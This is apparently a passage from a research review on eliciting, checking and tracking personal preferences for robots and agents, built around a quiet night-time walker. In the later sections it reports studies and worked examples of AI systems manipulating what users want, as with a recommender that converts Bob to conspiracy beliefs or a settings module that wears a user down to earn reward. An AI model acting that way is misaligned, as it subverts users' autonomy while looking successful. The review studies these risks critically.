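P3L predicted choices far better than the alternatives, and in the reaching task its policies also earned more reward. In the kitchen, however, predicting choices well did not guarantee successful policies. In the four-task version, P3L without identities predicted 72% of choices, but its policies succeeded in only 5% of attempts. They opened the microwave 18% of the time and almost never did any of the other three jobs. In the three-task version, the two forms of P3L predicted choices about equally well, but the policies from one succeeded in 80% of attempts and those from the other in 24%.

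Tien and colleagues found the same gap between accuracy and behaviour in ordinary reward learning, so a team using P3L without identities should judge it by how its policies behave.

P3L used 15 to 250 answers to adapt to a user, depending on the task, and 60 for the reaching task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 60 answers take three to five minutes and 250 take up to about 21. Each scripted user cared about exactly one objective, so the tests hardly cover users with mixed tastes.

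### One policy for all the weights

Fitting P3L's preference model took a few seconds, compared with five hours for VPL on the humanoid. But P3L then trains a new policy for every user, which took ten million simulated steps on the humanoid and is too slow for someone who wants a quieter walk the same day. Combining P3L with a conditioned policy would remove this wait, and VPL demonstrates most of what the combination requires.

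The policy would take the list of weights as an input and train on many different lists. VPL draws codes from a known normal distribution, but P3L has no such distribution over weights. Without annotator identities, a team can't work out which weights its annotators had, so it would have to sample lists broadly, and some of the training would go to preferences that nobody has. The team would also have to put the rewards for different lists on a common scale, as Poddar and colleagues do.

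P3L's reward also applies to a whole trajectory, while many offline algorithms need a reward for each step. A planner like AlignDiff's would fit better because it generates stretches of movement. The team could score every recorded segment along each direction and train the planner on these scores, treating them as strengths of unnamed attributes. A new user's answers would then set the target scores.

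A weight of 0.64 measures how much a user cares about a direction, but a planner needs a target strength for that direction. Setting every target to the maximum would often make the targets impossible to reach, as with MODULI's dataset-wide scale. The software could instead generate varied plans and choose the one with the highest weighted score.

Like weights over objectives, these weights work better for a user who wants as much as possible of something than for one who wants a particular amount. The embedding might curve in a way that allows for a preferred middle value, but nothing about the scripted users would have led P3L to learn such a curve. The team would also have to keep the embedding fixed, because changing its directions would make the trained policy and every user's saved weights useless.

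### Choosing which questions to ask

Sixty comparisons are a lot for a user who wants to get on with her evening, so the software should pick questions whose answers narrow down her taste quickly. A common measure of a question's value is its expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if her taste were known.

Suppose the software assigns equal probability to a user liking fast or slow walking. It could show her a fast clip and a slow clip, and under either taste it would predict her choice with 90% confidence. Before she answers, she is equally likely to pick either clip, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If her taste were known, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, so her answer provides 0.53 bits of information about her taste. If the two clips were almost identical, her answer would also have 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing her taste wouldn't reduce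 it, so the gain would be zero. A rule that picks the question with the most uncertain answer would rate these two questions equally.

Poddar and colleagues used this measure to choose the questions that reveal the most about a user's code. The policy then needed half as many questions to reach the same performance.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, addresses the harder problem of learning a whole reward network from one person's answers. Its method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty about 200 numbers that summarise the network's parameters. It draws 100 versions of the network from this distribution and picks questions for which they make confident but conflicting predictions. The limit was 60 questions, after eight to get started, from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

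In tests with scripted answers on 12 tasks, a better model of uncertainty helped more than better questions. PreferenceEKF predicted choices at least as well as four other ways of tracking uncertainty. Choosing its questions instead of asking random ones helped only slightly, and the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Choosing questions clearly helped a group of five separately trained networks, but on average that group still did worse than PreferenceEKF with random questions.

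When the study repeated the test with crowd workers' labels, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The study attributes this to the labels coming from many people with different tastes, while all five methods assume a single annotator. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the methods would work for a single user. But the positive results all come from scripted answers, so it remains unclear how many fewer questions a real person would have to answer.

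Choosing questions carefully probably helps more once a model has learned how people differ. VPL only has to find a user's position in a small space of codes, which a few well-chosen questions can do. PreferenceEKF starts with almost no knowledge of what anyone likes, so the answer to nearly any question is informative.

### Correcting the robot

People also reveal preferences when they take over from a robot that is about to make a mistake. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns each takeover into comparisons. It cuts the takeover into overlapping stretches of ten time steps, and the frozen robot policy generates its own actions from the starting point of each stretch. The method treats the human's actions as preferred to the robot's, and a small network learns to score actions from these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model.

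The score steers a flow-matching policy, π0.5, while it generates an action. At each step of the sampling, the software estimates the finished action from the current noisy one and adds the gradient of the score to the velocity:

new velocity = velocity + λ × gradient of the score at the estimated action.

For example, suppose one number in a noisy action is 0.2 halfway through sampling, with a predicted velocity of 0.6. The estimated finished value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the score rises as this number falls, with a gradient of −2, and λ is 0.1, the new velocity is 0.6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4. With a step of 0.1, the number moves to 0.24 instead of 0.26. The policy's weights do not change.

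A scorer trained only on takeovers may give strong gradients where nobody asked for a correction. Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for gradients above a cap, and another that pushes the gradient towards zero near actions from expert demonstrations. At the same guidance weight, average success was 90.5% with both penalties, 15% without the cap penalty, and 5% without the demonstration penalty. With neither, the robot was too unstable to test.

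The tests used a real arm that had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger, with 50 attempts for each. Before any corrections, the policy had been fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task and succeeded in 69% of attempts. Guidance raised this to 78.5% with ten episodes of takeovers per task, and to 90.5% with 50. A person controlled the arm for only about two to five seconds in each episode, so the corrections for a task took a few minutes at most. Training the whole policy on the same takeovers reached 84.5%.

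The scorer can also choose among finished actions. Generating five candidates and taking the highest-scoring one gave 92% success, but required five full samples per decision. When Tang and colleagues reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs, success with guidance fell to 63.5%, below the unguided policy, so the gain depended on the corrections.

These corrections fix errors in a task with a clear right answer, putting a plug in a socket, and most operators would make the same ones. Tang and colleagues did not test whether takeovers can teach a personal style. The method also counts everything the human does as better, including clumsy movements, so a scorer for style might learn how someone handles the controls instead of how she wants the robot to move. Tang and colleagues suspect a related problem in a variant of their scorer that compared time steps, which lowered success to 77%.

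A person can't take over a walking robot's joints to demonstrate a better stride, so the practical way to correct it is to go back to the controls and change a setting while it walks. Takeovers are more useful for robot arms and wheeled robots, which people can steer by hand or with a joystick.

### Comparing the routes on one task

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, tried several ways of finding out what a user wants, all with the same agent. Their robot searches for objects in simulated houses, and its single policy takes weights over five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which here means keeping clear of obstacles. In one scenario, which is close to the woman's request, it is midnight and the user wants the robot to find something without waking a child. The robot found its object in 60% of tests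 with equal weights, but in 50% when safety had priority.

The team inferred the weights in three ways:

- **From a demonstration**, by searching for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the user's actions. Only five numbers need fitting, so one demonstration can suffice.
- **From comparisons**, either between two clips or between two groups of clips. Each group comes from a different region of possible weights, and the software discards the region of the group that loses.
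- **From a description**, by asking ChatGPT to turn the scenario into weights.

The table compares the results with weights that human experts chose for the same scenarios. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions. The last column shows how often people correctly picked which of two trajectories suited a given scenario. The two trajectories were made for different scenarios, and guessing would give 50%.

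| What the user provides | Similarity to experts' weights | Correct picks by people |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of two clips | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 500 comparisons of two clips | 0.90 | not tested |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| One description | 0.61 | 60.0% |

Comparing small groups worked best on both measures. Hwang and colleagues point out that groups of two needed half as many answers as 50 ordinary comparisons. But the user watches 100 clips either way, so comparing groups means fewer decisions but no less viewing time.

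Equal weights, which ignore the user, provide a baseline for these similarities. The experts' example answers in the instructions for ChatGPT mostly give 0.6 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others, and equal weights have a similarity of 0.71 to such a list. If the experts' weights for the test scenarios followed the same pattern, one demonstration was no better than equal weights, and a description was slightly worse. Ordinary comparisons put all the weight on one objective, which under the same assumption gives a similarity of 0.95 if the objective is right and 0.16 if it is wrong. An average of 0.36 therefore means that 50 answers identified the right objective only about a quarter of the time.

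The description did better when people judged the results. It came second, with 60%, and required one sentence from the user. Even the best method got only 65%, so the robot's behaviour often failed to make the user's purpose clear. Hwang and colleagues also assume that a user's preference stays constant and is a weighted sum of the objectives.

#### Using several inputs together

The three routes estimate the same five weights, so the software could combine them. A demonstration and a set of comparisons each give a probability for any list of weights, and the software can multiply the two. Hwang and colleagues tested each route only by itself, but their results suggest starting with a description, because one sentence gives a rough setting with almost no effort. Comparisons near that setting can then refine it.

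People can also compare options and explain their choice in one answer. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to choose between two driving paths and give a reason, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a network on 350 comparisons to predict both the choice and the reason. A simulated off-road vehicle trained on the network's reward and the task reward reached its goal in 77.5% of runs, against 67.5% with the task reward alone. The baseline used neither the choices nor the reasons, so the gain reflects the human feedback as a whole, not the reasons alone.

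If the woman with the walker picks the slower of two clips and marks "quieter" as the reason, the software has grounds to lower the stride length as well as the speed. Her choice alone wouldn't show which difference between the clips mattered to her.

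## Checking that the request is what the user wants, and keeping it current

Suppose the software has settled on a speed of 0.2 and a stride length of 0.2 for the woman's night-time walk, and she has accepted the clip it showed her. The walk can still go wrong at three points:

- The request gap lies between what she wants and the target. She wants quiet, but the target describes slow, short steps, and a heavy machine can take slow, short steps loudly.
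- The scoring gap lies between the target and the attribute strength model's reading of it. The workers marked falls as short strides, so the model may count a collapse as a stride length of 0.2.
- The control gap lies between that reading and what the body does. The model may read the target correctly and the planner may still produce a speed of 0.4.

An agent that hits 0.2 in every trial has closed the control gap, but it may still keep the whole house awake. Researchers have mostly measured the control gap, and none of the results described here bear on the request gap. Dong and colleagues' matching test measures only the control gap, because the same model labels the recordings and grades the walk. Their sorting test, which uses human evaluators, measures the scoring and control gaps together. Tien and colleagues' rewards were accurate on unseen pairs but still taught the wrong behaviour,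 which shows how hard a scoring gap can be to detect.

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that standard metrics for agents that take weights over objectives can miss the control gap, because they don't measure whether changing the weights changes the behaviour as intended. An agent can score well on them while hardly reacting to the weights. Hypervolume, for example, depends only on the set of results the agent can reach. An agent that walks fast when the user asks for quiet, and quietly when she asks for speed, has the same hypervolume as one that does what she asks.

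*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, measures five things separately: how strongly the behaviour responds to a setting, whether a higher setting always gives more of the behaviour, whether other behaviour stays the same, whether the robot still does its task, and how often it fails. The ranking of training methods by the usual metrics differed between two independently built control systems. But methods that combined the objectives later in training were consistently better at changing one behaviour without disturbing the others.

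### Wishes that the controls leave out

The walker's five attributes don't include quietness. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a similar problem for people who correct a robot by hand. One push on the arm changes many features at once, and no push can express a preference about an object or about how two objects relate. The paper's method keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person rearrange the scene, so only the moved object can explain the edit. It learned preferences that corrections of the robot alone could not convey. The same approach could work for the walker. If the woman is content with a gait on carpet but objects to the same gait on floorboards, then she cares about the noise, and lowering the speed further is a poor way to give her what she wants.

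Some preferences form only when a person sees the behaviour. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test for assistants that help people choose products, simulated users keep certain preferences to themselves until the assistant mentions the specific option, and may then reveal a new requirement when shown a product that meets all the earlier ones. Real people also revise their first opinions. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants used a navigation robot over repeated sessions. One participant at first refused to let the robot deal with other people, but later found that the robot was better at asking them to move than the participant was. A user's "yes" on the first evening is therefore weak evidence, and it makes sense to ask again after a week of use.

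A user's approval of a description is even weaker evidence of what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) used an interview to produce a written specification of what each participant wanted to see. Participants added to these specifications and approved them, but they did not prefer the resulting feeds. Part of the reason was that the interview had not found out which preferences mattered most, so a simpler baseline that put a few details first could do better. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences. AlignDiff's mask can't express such a ranking. Reading "speed 0.2, stride length 0.2" back to the woman would check only that the software had recorded her words, so she has to judge the walk itself, in her own house and at night.

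### Preferences, choices and interests

Suppose she asks for the quietest possible walk, gets it, and then can't hear the machine behind her on the dark stairs. The machine has satisfied her preference but harmed her interests. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that cases like this come from treating preferences as the goal. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. The woman asks for 0.2 because she values her family's sleep. If her family goes away for a week, that reason no longer applies, but the stored setting is still 0.2.

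They state that their argument is limited in scope. Satisfying preferences is good enough for a bounded system in a narrow setting, where people know how to trade one value against another, as they do when they buy groceries or plan a trip. Such a system can also have separate preferences for separate contexts and let the user switch between modes. A walker with a day mode and a night mode fits that description fairly well. The objection applies to assistants that serve a person across many areas of life for years, because a reward learned in one context is unlikely to hold in another and because the person changes.

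The argument also doesn't apply to most of AlignDiff's training. A worker who says which clip is faster is judging the clips against a criterion, not expressing her own preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same observation about the labels used to train language models, which record how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness. In AlignDiff, users express a preference only when they set the target, so the criticism applies only to that step.

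They propose replacing preferences with the norms of a role, which the people affected should negotiate. In their account, a good assistant does not pretend to know what someone wants in a new context. It leaves hard choices to the person and helps her make informed decisions. It puts her values ahead of a passing request, and it may refuse to harm others.

The difficult part is giving values priority over requests. Software that overrides a request has to infer the values behind it, and if it infers them wrongly, the woman loses control of a machine in her own home. Respect for her autonomy is part of the same ideal, and it suggests a milder rule. The software can warn her about the stairs and then do as she asks, if she is the only one at risk.

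#### What people say and what they choose

You can learn what a person prefers by asking her or by watching what she chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 people who chose between gambles for money. Each person made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the person's next 13 choices, once using the first 13 choices and once using only the instructions. It was right 74% of the time with the choices and 71% with the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

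The advantage of choices over written instructions is real but small, less than half a question in 13. It comes mainly from people's trouble with writing, since instructions written by an AI predicted about as well as choices did. Results also varied widely between people. About half did better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well through both. People could not tell which group they were in, and when they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did no better than chance.

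This experiment can't show which source serves people better, because it measures success by further choices. An agent that copies someone's bad habits would score well. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives two reasons for distrusting choices: people prefer some things that harm them, and choices are reliable evidence only about situations people have faced.

Studies of social media feeds support asking users what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults in the US compare feeds, and found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to the usual ranking by engagement. Participants thought that platforms keep using engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value. In *Compass* (2026), users could attach example videos to the kinds of content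 they wanted more of. Their feeds matched these wishes from the start, whereas the feeds of a comparison system only moved gradually towards them over the study.

### A short test for an agent

A team that knows what a user wants still has to check that the agent will do it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to build a driver's test for agents, a handful of questions that an agent must answer correctly to pass. They define an agent as aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, its expected return under the human's reward is at most ε below the best possible.

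The test works because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the agent's reward need not equal the human's. In one example, a robot crosses a grid towards a green cell. The human's reward is 50 for the green cell, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue cell, which stands for water. Suppose the tester offers the robot a path over three white cells and a path over two white cells and a blue one. Leaving out discounting, the robot prefers the dry path exactly when its weight for white is higher than its weight for blue. A robot with weights of 10, −2 and −5 for green, white and blue answers correctly although its weights differ from the human's, while one with weights of 10, −2 and −1 fails because it prefers the path through water.

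Each correct answer rules out half of all possible weights. In the grid example, the only other question needed is whether the robot prefers reaching the green cell to crossing more white cells. A robot that answers both questions correctly will behave as the human wants everywhere in that grid. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot that is indifferent to everything would accept any behaviour, including the right one.

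The guarantee needs strong assumptions:

1. The robot always takes the action that is best under some reward of its own.
2. Both rewards are weighted sums of features that the human and the robot share.
3. The tester can ask the robot about its reward, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between trajectories.

If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, an exact guarantee is impossible, since the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues offer shortcuts for that case, such as testing the robot in states where a wrong action does the most harm, but a bad robot can still pass these tests.

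They also tried the method on simulated driving, where the human's reward has to be inferred from comparisons. When a script played the human, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions collected. In a first pilot study with labels from real people, a test was 72% accurate, which is low for a certificate.

AlignDiff's walker does not meet the first assumption, because its planner imitates recordings and does not maximise a reward. Good answers in six situations therefore imply little about a seventh. Each plan also starts from random noise, so one good walk does not guarantee that the next will be good. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to check an agent across infinitely many others, but all of those environments must share one reward. Changing the walker's control settings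 changes its aim, so the test would have to be repeated.

#### Counting the settings

If each of the five attributes is either off or at one of three levels, the controls have 4⁵ = 1,024 settings, including one with everything off. Recording 20 five-second clips of each setting would produce 20,480 clips, which take more than 28 hours to watch. Even 20 clips without a fall are weak evidence about safety, because a walker that falls in 14% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 20 attempts without falling. Changes between settings add more to check, as there are more than a million ordered pairs.

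Published checks are much sparser. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) describes a controller for a heavy vehicle's engine and battery that balances six objectives. A single training run gave workable results on a grid of 32 preferences and took no more computation than training for one fixed set of weights. But six weights that sum to one, in steps of a quarter, allow 126 combinations. Checking a policy for all preferences takes more work than checking it for one, although training it may not, which supports Kim and colleagues' case for having only a few policies to validate.

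A team would have much less to test if control were selective, meaning that a user could change one attribute, such as speed, without changing the others. The team could then test the attributes singly and in pairs, which takes 15 settings with one attribute on and 90 with two, or about three hours of clips. It would first have to establish that control is selective, and it should add combinations that are rare in the recordings, such as high speed with short strides. It could offer the tested settings as presets and label the rest as untested.

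### Preferences that the agent can change

All of these checks assume that the woman's wishes do not change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change that state. An action can therefore be bad for the person as she is now but good for the person she will become.

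Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, two exposures add up to 0 and three to 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have essentially this objective. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that influencing the user earns more total reward over a long enough period whenever the average reward afterwards is higher than the best average without influence.

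If the system keeps using Bob's original reward and he starts as a believer, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he loses interest. A system that plans only one step ahead can still influence him badly, because it will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses his trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only permitted behaviour. The most restrictive one allows an action only if no version of the person would be worse off than without the system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

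#### Whether following a setting avoids the problem

AlignDiff's planner has no incentive to change what the woman wants. It learned to reproduce recordings, and it picks the plan closest to the current setting. It does not predict her state of mind, and its plans for the walker cover about one second, so nothing it can plan would move the setting towards an easier target.

The walker can still influence what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available, so a woman whose walker never manages a really slow walk may stop wanting one. Her saved setting can also become outdated, as Bob's original reward does, although she can change it with one movement of a control.

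The incentive returns when a team trains the software around the planner on her reactions. Suppose a module suggests a setting every evening and earns 1 point for each night she leaves the controls alone. At her preferred speed of 0.2, the walker stumbles one night in five and she adjusts it, so the module earns 0.8 points a night on average. If it suggests 0.5 instead, she corrects it for three nights and then gives up, so it earns 1 point every night after that. Both strategies have earned 12 points after 15 nights, but after 30 nights the module has 27 points from wearing her down, compared with 24 if it had suggested the speed she wanted.

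Satisfaction scores can't detect such a module. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring whether people get what they ask for cannot separate systems that respect their users from systems that shape what users ask for. A record of the requests she made before seeing any suggestion would help, because a steady drift towards the suggestions would then be visible.

The wording of a question can also change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers reworded the comparison question to bring people's answers closer to the formula their learning method assumed. With one formula, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but with another, the rewording helped only when there was plenty of data. A team that wants to track someone's taste over months should therefore keep its wording fixed, or it may mistake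 the effect of new wording for a change in taste.

### Telling a lasting change from noise

People also contradict themselves without changing their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

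Some of the change was more than noise. Models fitted to each session differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI system should follow a considered change in preferences and ignore the effects of tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that the two cannot be distinguished from choices alone.

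A single contradictory answer is therefore weak evidence that the woman's preference has changed. Suppose she answers against her real preference 15% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that her preference has reversed since last month. If she now picks the faster of two clips, the probability of a real change rises to 23%. A second such answer raises it to 63% and a third to 90%. This assumes independent mistakes, so the three answers should come from different evenings. The 15% is a guess based on kidney patients, and a team could estimate her own rate by repeating one comparison within a session.

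The night-time request reflects a real but temporary preference, because she goes back to fast walking in the morning. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) handles this case with a language model that checks whether a remark shows a change in an earlier preference. The model treats phrases like "no longer" as a change, but not "I like X when tired". It can detect only changes that people put into words.

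Tests of such software need to cover all of these cases. *AdaHome* (2026) tests a smart-home assistant on sequences of eight requests that contain a stable routine, a temporary deviation or a permanent shift. A standard method that looks up past requests took two turns on average to adapt to a permanent shift, but adapted successfully in only 30% of the sequences. The simulated users in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) signal a change openly, only indirectly or not at all. About 10% of them never change, which lets researchers count false alarms.

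*PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose taste gradually reverses, so that an option once worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 ends up worth 0.1. Three quarters of the users changed over three rounds, and every method did badly during that time. In the fourth round, PEARL, which had kept trying out options during the change, overtook a method that always chose the apparent best option, and in the tenth it led by 3.6 points. But in a house at night, trying out options means walks that the user did not ask for, so it would be better to show her clips instead.

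### When to ask again

Answering a question takes the user some effort, and software that counts only the benefit to the current task will ask too few. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel. It doesn't need the user's seat preference for that booking, but the answer would be useful for every later flight. The walker's software could also count later benefits. If a question takes the woman 20 seconds and saves her 5 seconds of adjustment each night, it has saved as much time as it took by the fourth night, but software that counted only tonight's benefit would never ask it.

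Two further rules keep the questions short. In *AskStream* (2026), which tests assistants that watch live video, the assistant should ask when a stored preference is out of date or conflicts with the present request, and ask only about the aspect in doubt. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes how to choose the clips for such a question. The method identifies the features that earlier input has already settled and picks pairs of clips that differ in the others. If the woman has just lowered the speed herself, the two clips in the next pair should have the same speed but different stride lengths.

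Larger changes in what the user wants call for starting over. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can shift over months as their lives change, while most measures of AI systems assume fixed preferences. An injury or a new baby may make the old settings useless as a starting point.

### Requests that affect other people

Two people share the walker, and a setting that suits one can disturb the other. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a similar conflict, in which a caregiver wants a robot to repeat a health test because the measurements are sometimes inaccurate, but the patient has no time. The robot weighs the arguments on each side and reconsiders when someone withdraws an argument or it observes something new. Doing this for the walker would require reasons as well as settings, and AlignDiff has no input for reasons.

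Some requests could injure a bystander. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot can obey a command, refuse it, ask for clarification or suggest a safer alternative. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70% of the risky commands, and one that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk caused harm on 26%. Agents trained by reinforcement learning stayed below 2% with familiar kinds of user. With unfamiliar users and noisier estimates of risk, their harm rate rose to 8–11%, and they refused far more often. Without the options to clarify and suggest alternatives, one agent's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

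They also asked 54 people to rate written scenarios, such as a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate above its rated load. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.8 when the robot obeyed, 6.1 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.2 when it refused and offered another way. The raters were mostly young adults in Ukraine. Every request was clearly dangerous, so we can't tell from this study how people react when a robot refuses a harmless one.

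A robot might also learn restraint from its general objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that rewards people's ability to reach their goals and penalises unequal power. This is expected to make a robot reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, but that is a hypothesis without formal analysis.

AlignDiff's planner accepts any five numbers, so a limit on speed near other people would have to come from outside the preference signal, for instance from a cost that takes priority over the user's settings in Jia and How's steering method. The software should also tell the user when the limit applies, or she will keep raising a setting that no longer has any effect.
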